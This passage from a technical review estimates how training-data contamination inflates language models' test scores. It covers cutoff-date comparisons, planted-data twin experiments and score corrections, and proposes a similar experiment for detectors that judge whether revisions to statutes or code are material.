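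Four models with cutoffs in 2024 did not show the same pattern. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed almost no jump. DeepSeek-V3's estimated jump at its cutoff was 5.1 points, which was not significant, and the estimates were larger at dates two and three months earlier. GPT-5 had a significant negative jump of 11.9 points because the control models improved more than it did on the newer problems. A mismatched control can therefore produce a larger difference than those found for GPT-4o and Claude, so the timing of their jumps is better evidence of memory than the size.

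### Forecasting results and their detection limits

Zhang and Stadie found one jump on forecasting questions from ForecastBench, which stores forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known. Those forecasts cannot contain memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions after the outcomes were known and compared its scores with the stored forecasts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 higher in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is about the same as the improvement from 60% to 71% in the earlier example.

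This estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. It was robust to several changes to the analysis, including removing one of the two older models. But the method also found a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had no cutoff. Across all the dates without a cutoff, including those for a second model, the largest jump in either direction was 0.048. The December result is larger, but the false signals show that the confidence intervals don't capture every source of error.

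With MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not significant. Both controls have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, in which case subtracting their scores removed part of the inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 also showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs against these controls.

A result of "no significant jump" is informative only alongside a detection limit, the smallest true effect the test would probably have found. Zhang and Stadie set this limit at 2.8 times the standard error, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For the four models tested against MiniMax-M3 and Claude, the limits ranged from 0.053 to 0.111. A jump as large as GPT-5.5's, 0.078, would have been below the limits for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

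The table shows a separate difference-in-differences test with GPT-5 as the control. It compares 265 questions from before July 2025 with 1,207 from after that date.

| Model | Gap before adjustment | Adjusted estimate | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
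| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

Only MiniMax-M3's gap was significant before the adjustment, and no adjusted estimate is significantly positive. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, perhaps because GPT-5's score changed too much between the periods. None of the five estimates is significant when Gemini 3.1 Pro is the control.

The test could also miss inflation in Qwen3.5's scores. The model's developer gives only a year, 2026, for its training cutoff, so the model may have memorized outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memorization raised both scores equally, subtracting one from the other would remove the inflation. The result therefore rules out a large difference in inflation between the two periods, but both scores could still be heavily inflated.

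### Dates and exposure in revision histories

Nobody appears to have used either method on edit detection. A forecasting question has one crucial date, the day its outcome becomes known, whereas a revision pair may have different dates for the new wording, the commentary and any court ruling that settles the label. The wording and commentary are often public before the revision's official date, so sorting edits by that date treats some exposed edits as unseen.

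Errors like this shrink the jump. If exposure has the same average effect on every exposed edit:

observed jump = effect of exposure × (share exposed just before the cutoff − share exposed just after it)

Suppose exposure raises accuracy by 10 points, and the model has seen 90% of the edits dated just before the cutoff but also 30% of those dated just after it. The observed jump is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 points. Using the earliest public date for each edit would bring the 30% closer to zero.

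The evaluator can also repeat the analysis, sorting edits once by the date the new wording appeared and once by the date of its first public explanation. A sharper jump with the explanation dates would suggest that the detector memorized commentary, while a sharper jump with the wording dates would suggest that it memorized the text itself. This works only if the two dates are far enough apart, as they often are for statutes. A commit and its message normally appear together, so dates can't separate their effects.

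A contaminated test may show no jump at the cutoff if new versions become scarce in the training data well before then. Several models predict versions of Wikipedia from years before their cutoffs better than later ones. Such a model might have memorized many edits from 2018 but few from the months before its 2023 cutoff. Difference-in-differences could still detect the inflation by comparing the 2018 edits with edits made after the cutoff, but the longer interval makes it harder to find a control whose score without contamination changes by the same amount.

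Both methods also assume that memory has no effect after the cutoff, but when an old page gets a new edit, the detector may remember the old version. In the invented example, suppose memory of old wording misleads the target on some later edits and lowers its score from 80% to 78%. Without that effect, the target's score would have fallen by 6 points instead of 8, and the estimated inflation would be 2 points instead of 4. If the control remembers the old wording too, part of the error cancels. Testing on edits to pages created after the cutoff avoids this problem.

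Detectors may rely less on recent knowledge than forecasters, because the prompt contains both texts, but the mix of edits can change over time. Forecasting tests can use the crowd's forecast to adjust for difficulty. Detector tests have no such measure, but evaluators could ask people to judge the same pairs without seeing the dates, then compare the detector's accuracy on older and newer edits that people find equally hard.

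### How many edits the estimate needs

Difference-in-differences combines four scores, each with its own random error, so it needs far more items than an ordinary accuracy test. With n edits in each period, the detection limit is:

limit = 2.8 × √((V_before + V_after) ÷ n)

V is the variance, across edits, of the target's score minus the control's, where a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. V is smaller when the two models tend to get the same edits wrong.

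The table uses the accuracies from the invented example. It shows how many edits each period would need if the models' mistakes were unrelated, and how many if they had a correlation of 0.5.

| Inflation to detect | Unrelated mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | About 3,400 | About 1,700 |
| 9 points | About 660 | About 340 |

With 300 edits per period, the detection limit would be about 13 points for unrelated mistakes and about 10 for correlated ones, so the test would probably miss the 4-point inflation in the example.

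These figures assume that edits are independent, but edits to the same statute or code repository often share a subject and style. If the test takes ten edits from each document and the results within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of edits rises by a factor of 1.9, from 1,700 to about 3,200.

A jump estimate needs these numbers within a few months of the cutoff. Wikipedia and the large code-hosting sites have enough edits for that, though someone still has to label them. Few legislatures amend thousands of sections in a few months, so tests on statutes will usually have to cover longer periods and rely more on the control model.

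## Measuring inflation by planting revisions in training data

Researchers who train their own models don't have to search for a suitable control model, because they can make one. They train two models in the same way, add test material to the training data of only one, and give both the same test:

inflation = score of the model with planted material − score of its twin

The twin model, trained without the planted revisions, provides the score without exposure, which difference-in-differences can only estimate. The researchers also decide what the other model is trained on and how often, so they can measure the effect of each kind of exposure separately. The main drawback is the cost of training, so most of these models are much smaller than the ones people use, and inflation may differ from one model to another.

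Nobody appears to have planted revision pairs and then tested a detector. The available evidence comes from question answering, forecasting, translation and security flaw detection.

### From one copy to 256

The core of *Hubble* is four matched pairs of models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. In each pair, the standard model was trained only on the web text, while the perturbed model was also trained on planted book passages, biographies and test questions. The developers first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that they knew exactly how many copies were in the training data. They then randomly assigned each test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment keeps the number of copies independent of a question's difficulty, whereas questions that are widely copied outside an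 experiment may also be unusually easy or hard.

Zhang and Stadie re-analysed the published scores of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, averaging four tests. For each number of copies, they subtracted the standard model's accuracy from the perturbed model's. They then subtracted the difference for questions with no copies from each result.

| Copies in training | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
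|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The gain from one copy is too small to distinguish from zero, and most of the increase comes between 4 and 64 copies. A famous statute or Wikipedia article could easily have that many copies on the web, but an obscure one might not.

On questions with no copies, the perturbed model scored 2.2 points below the standard one. Two separately trained models can differ that much by chance, but the planted questions may also have made the model worse at similar questions it hadn't seen. *Hubble* reports such harm on WinoGrande, a test of what a word in a sentence refers to. Harm of this kind would offset part of the inflation in a whole test's score. If 30% of the items appeared 16 times and the rest never did, the table implies an inflation of 0.30 × 20.7 = 6.2 points. If the 2.2-point loss was real harm, the score would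 rise by only 6.2 − 2.2 = 4.0 points.

### Planting only the outcome

*Hubble*'s planted questions include their answers, so the gains combine familiarity with the text and knowledge of the answer. Zhang and Stadie separated the two in a forecasting experiment. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both were trained on news-style documents about past events, mixed into 95 million tokens of other text. The documents were the same for both copies, except that one copy's set had the outcomes removed.

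The experiment randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents to each of 988 yes-or-no questions. Because the number varied by question, two training runs were enough to test all five amounts. Training on the outcome reduced the average squared error by about 0.01 with one document, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With no documents, the difference was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.017), so training on the outcomes of some questions didn't noticeably improve the forecasts for others.

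Despite that null result, the planted documents had a side effect. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the twin trained on them gave "yes" a probability about 9 percentage points lower, even on questions with no documents. This barely raised the error on the earlier questions, where "yes" was rare, but raised it by 0.028 on later questions, where "yes" was right 35.5% of the time. Similarly, a detector trained on many notes about material edits might become more likely to answer MATERIAL on edits that no note describes.

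The twin without outcomes also improved. Its squared error on the topics of the planted documents was 0.036 lower than the original model's, and including the outcomes lowered the error by a further 0.024 on average. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself. Still, training on text about a subject helped even when the text didn't contain the answer, and training on two versions of a statute without commentary might help a detector in the same way.

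### Testing the pull model

Zhang and Stadie also used the twins to test their formula for helpful memory, in which w is the fraction of the way to the truth that memory moves a probability. They estimated w from how far one twin's probabilities had moved, then predicted the reduction in error for questions sorted into five groups by the other twin's error. The estimated w rose from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64.

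The prediction fell within the confidence interval in four of the five groups at 16 documents and in three at 64. At 64 documents, the measured reduction rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest, but the formula predicted a larger reduction for the hardest group. Memory had moved the probabilities in that group only about 16% of the way to the truth, compared with about halfway in the three easiest groups.

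Sorting by the other twin's error can exaggerate this pattern, because the "hardest" group then includes questions on which that twin was merely unlucky. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions again by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand. At 64 documents, the reductions were then nearly equal, at 0.068 for the most certain third, 0.068 for the middle third and 0.053 for the least certain third. At 16 documents, the least certain third showed no reduction, compared with a predicted 0.125. These results make it doubtful that memory inflates detection scores most on edits that look hard in advance.

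### Leaked labels in flaw detection

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on detectors. In *Chasing Shadows*, they studied models that label code as vulnerable or safe. They set aside 20% of each of three datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, as a test set. For each dataset, they further trained (fine-tuned) the code model CodeT5+ on labelled examples, then repeated the training with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test items added to the training data.

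Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score kept rising almost linearly as the leaked share grew. Accuracy would rise linearly if each leaked item had the same average effect, but F1 wouldn't necessarily do so.

These gains are probably larger than pretraining would produce. Each leaked item appeared ten times at the end of CodeT5+'s training, with its label and in the format of the test. In pretraining, a repository's code usually appears once or a few times, among billions of other documents and without a label.

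Evertz and colleagues also tested whether seven general models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had memorized PrimeVul. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions, with the project name and commit identifier. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They also searched the web crawls listed for GPT-3, found no pages from the projects, and concluded that leakage is unlikely.

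Neither check rules it out. A trace of a sample too weak for the model to recall could still change a one-word verdict. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its crawls are weak evidence about later models whose developers also collected code directly from repositories. *VulKey* did find 13 of 435 PrimeVul samples in StarCoder's training data.

### Text without labels

Most revision pairs appear in training data without a label, so the effect of text alone matters more than these experiments suggest. The GPT-2 models in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* allow a direct comparison between text alone and text with labels. The table gives scores out of 100.

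| Test | No test material | Test texts only | Texts, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

On SQuAD and the news summaries, adding the answers produced two to three times the gain from the texts alone. SST-2 is the test most like edit detection because it has two possible labels. On that test, the texts alone helped more than the texts with labels. But 56% of its items are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would outscore all three models, and the exposed models may have improved only because they gave that answer more often. The MMLU scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing, so only SQuAD and the news summaries are informative.

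On several measures, the GPT-2 models' scores peaked at around ten copies and then fell, sometimes below the clean model's score at 20 copies. In *Hubble*, accuracy still rose slightly between 64 and 256 copies. The GPT-2 corpus had only 3.3 billion tokens, so 20 copies there amounted to about 12 times as many copies per token as 256 copies in *Hubble*'s larger corpus.

### One side of a pair or both

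Translation tests are a useful comparison because, like revision histories, they consist of pairs of texts. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and planted test sentences, their translations, or both in the training data. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

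| Planted text | Closest case in a revision history | Effect on BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original or translation alone | One version of a page | Small and inconsistent |
| Both, far apart in training | Both versions, from different crawls | Larger than for the translation alone |
| Both, as separate texts in one training step | Both versions, close together by chance | Larger again |
| Both together, in the test's format | A dataset of old and new texts side by side | Largest, up to 30 points |

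When the researchers planted only one side of each pair, scores changed about as much on a later, unplanted test as on the planted one, and adding more copies made little difference. Any gain therefore seems to come from general practice rather than memory of particular sentences. But a model that had seen both sides separately did better than one that had seen only the translation, so it could partly connect the two texts. This extra gain was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model.

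A model may remember "may" from one revision when the page now says "shall", a conflict that doesn't arise between a remembered translation and the sentence to be translated. *Hubble* includes a test closer to the revision case, using WinoGrande sentences, which come in pairs where a small change reverses the answer. For example, in "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" means the vase, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the box. The perturbed models did worse on the partners of planted sentences than on sentences they hadn't seen, so remembering one version led to mistakes on a near-duplicate with the opposite answer.

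*Hubble* compares planted sentences with their paraphrases. This resembles a case where a model was trained on one side of a cosmetic edit, but the model's preference for one wording doesn't show how it would judge the pair.

Commentary on an edit rarely looks like a test item, so the evidence on whether it inflates scores is mixed. When *Hubble* planted WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and tested the models with fill-in-the-blank versions, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help the models answer the originals. But with invented biographies repeated many times, the larger model was better at recalling facts from a person's name alone after training on varied paraphrases than after training on exact copies. Zhang and Stadie's documents changed answers to yes-or-no questions even though they were ordinary prose. Commentary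 that describes a widely discussed amendment in many different words resembles the biographies and news documents more than a leaked test question.

### Fresh data, post-training and model size

Further training on other text weakens a model's memory of planted text. In *Hubble*, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, even though both training sets contained the same number of copies of the planted text. When the developers planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorized it.

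Kocyigit and colleagues found the same fading in translation. One planted set of 100 copies raised the score by about 70 BLEU points at first, but only about 40 of those points remained after another 100,000 training steps. They found the largest lasting effect when they spread copies evenly through training. *Hubble*, by contrast, found more memorization from planting everything in the last quarter of training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so copies of a statute are likely to be spread throughout training, whatever their dates.

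A model can retain information from contaminated data after the effect on its test scores fades. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models on five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test near the start of 25 billion tokens of further pretraining. By the end, these models scored about the same as matching models trained without the tests. The researchers then trained both sets of models on clean examples of the same tasks, and the contaminated models again scored higher. The gap was more than 2 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons and reached 4 points in one model.

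The gap also depended on the kind of post-training. Fine-tuning on worked answers widened it only on the planted tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, also widened it on related tests that nobody had planted, though by less. An evaluator who compares only pretrained models could therefore miss inflation that appears in the finished detector.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Fine-tuning on similar problems made models better at predicting the test solutions if they had seen fewer than ten copies, and worse if they had seen more. Five copies would fall in the range where fine-tuning helped. Kocyigit and Yildirim also measured the gap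 between twins, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, so both results can be right.

Larger models usually memorize more. Full pairs inflated BLEU about 2.5 times as much in Kocyigit and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one, and *Hubble*'s larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. A commercial model has many more parameters but also far more training data to dilute each copy, so results from small models can't simply be extrapolated to it.

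In the MATH experiment, contamination stopped helping when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words also removed much of the gain, since one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of a memorized solution hundreds of tokens long. This is much less likely to happen to a detector, which answers with a single word.

### Removing test material instead

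Researchers can also do the reverse and remove test material that is already in the data. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 compared two late-stage training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with detected test material removed and one with it left in. Scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and the mathematics test Minerva were substantially higher when the test material was left in. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored near zero either way.

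GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after Ai2 removed the leaked copies. The developers of Marin 32B, another open model, had seen the same effect and suggested that it occurred because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. This resembles *Hubble*'s result on WinoGrande and suggests that a leaked label can lower a detector's score if the prompt presents the edit differently from the leaked copy.

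Other removal experiments found small effects or none. In *MegaScience* (2025), removing questions that a language model had identified as contaminated lowered average scores by 1.6, 0.5 and 0.2 points for three science datasets and raised them for a fourth. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found no loss on MMLU or HellaSwag after removing text from its web corpus that matched those benchmarks. Ai2's tool also searches for matching text, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which uses a modified version, warns that the tool can't find paraphrased or translated items. Any that remain reduce the measured difference between the runs with and without removal.

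Removal can also overstate contamination. For DROP alone, Ai2 deleted more than 60,000 practice examples along with the test items, so some of the drop in scores may reflect lost practice. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) avoids this by splitting a test in half at random and training one model on each half. Both models get the same amount of practice, but only one is trained on the questions used for scoring. That model scored 17.2 points higher than the other in one comparison and 24.6 points higher in another.

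### Correcting a score by spiking

A developer can also use planted items to correct a model's score when other test items have contaminated its training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes spiking as adding some test items to the training data a known number of times and keeping others out. The developer can then use the model's behavior on the exposed and unexposed items to estimate which of the remaining items it has memorized.

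The method needs up to three numbers for each item. Let y be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, m the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and c the estimated probability that the model would have been right without exposure. Wei and colleagues get m from a membership score, which they convert to a probability using the spiked items. They estimate c from another language model's confidence in the correct answer. The simplest correction gives less weight to items the model has probably seen:

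weighted score = Σ (1 − m) × y ÷ Σ (1 − m)

A combined correction replaces part of each suspicious result with an estimate of the honest one:

combined score = average of [m × c + (1 − m) × y]

Suppose m = 0.8 and c = 0.5. If a detector judges the registrar's edit correctly, the edit contributes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to the combined score instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the corrections on *Hubble*, using the standard model's score as the true score. They repeatedly drew samples of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table shows the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points.

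| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
| Weighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Estimates of c alone | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

With one copy, the corrections barely helped or made the score less accurate, but there was little inflation to correct. The last column is more worrying for revision histories. When contamination affected only hard questions, dropping suspicious items left an easier test, so the weighted score stayed far too high. When it affected only easy questions, the uncorrected score was off by 0.5 points, and the score after the combined correction was off by 11.2. If well-known edits differ in difficulty from obscure ones, a correction could therefore increase the error.

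Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the weighted score for heavily repeated questions, though estimating c took several hundred. A developer may not need to spike the test itself. With heavy contamination, calibrating on Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, almost as much as calibrating on MMLU. At 16 copies, however, calibrating on the Wikipedia passages slightly increased the error.

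The test items in *Hubble* are repeated word for word, so its results are limited to exact copies, as Wei and colleagues note. With revision histories, a membership score may be high because the model has seen another version of the page. The score may also miss the commentary entirely, because an explanatory note needn't resemble either version. A developer could address both problems by planting old versions, new versions and notes separately.

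### A proposed experiment on revision pairs

The design below is a proposal based on what worked in the experiments above. It plants each version and the commentary separately, then tests the model as a detector.

The researchers would first invent several thousand revision pairs, such as two versions of a section of an imaginary statute. Half the edits would be material and half cosmetic, and lawyers would check these labels. Because the texts are invented, the researchers wouldn't need to remove real ones from the training data, though they should still search it for close matches. They would then assign the pairs at random to five groups, with the same split of material and cosmetic edits in each.

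| Group | What the planted model reads | What a change in its score could show |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | Nothing about the pair | A general shift toward one verdict |
| Old only | 16 copies of the old text | Whether old wording interferes with reading the new text |
| New only | 16 copies of the new text | Whether new wording interferes with reading the old text |
| Both | 8 copies of each | Whether the texts help without a stated answer |
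| Both with commentary | 8 copies of each, and notes on the edit's effect | How much the stated answer adds |

Every planted group would get the same number of copies, because near-duplicates strengthen the model's memory of the words they share. The groups without commentary would get short notes that name the section but don't describe the change, just as Zhang and Stadie removed outcomes from one twin's documents. The commentary should describe equal numbers of material and cosmetic edits, so that the model doesn't learn to favour one verdict.

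The old text, new text and notes should appear as separate documents throughout training, as they would in a shuffled web crawl. The twin would read the same amount of similar text about other invented statutes, none of it used in the test. For each group, the effect of exposure is then:

effect = (planted model's accuracy − twin's accuracy) − (the same difference for "neither version")

The researchers should calculate this separately for material and cosmetic edits, because more MATERIAL verdicts would raise accuracy on material edits and lower it on cosmetic ones. They should also report the "neither version" difference itself, because subtracting it hides any general shift. They should test both models after pretraining and again after identical post-training, because an effect that has faded by the first test could return by the second.

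The number of pairs depends on how often the twins disagree. If one is right and the other wrong on 20% of pairs, the detection limit is:

limit = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.20 ÷ pairs per group)

Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,250 pairs per group, or twice that to detect it separately for material and cosmetic edits. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 310. With 200-token passages, planting 16 copies of 1,250 pairs in each of the four planted groups would add 16 million tokens, or 0.016% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is a smaller share than *Hubble* planted.

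Training both models from scratch would be most realistic. Starting both from the same partly trained model would be cheaper, and Kocyigit and colleagues cut their total training cost by more than half this way. Using LoRA would be cheaper still, but it places all the exposure at the end of training, so it probably exaggerates the effect. A larger experiment could vary the number of copies from 2 to 128.

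An evaluator could then estimate another model's inflation by weighting each measured effect by the share of test pairs in that state of exposure. This assumes the effects are the same in both models, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes before using the estimate to correct a commercial detector's score.
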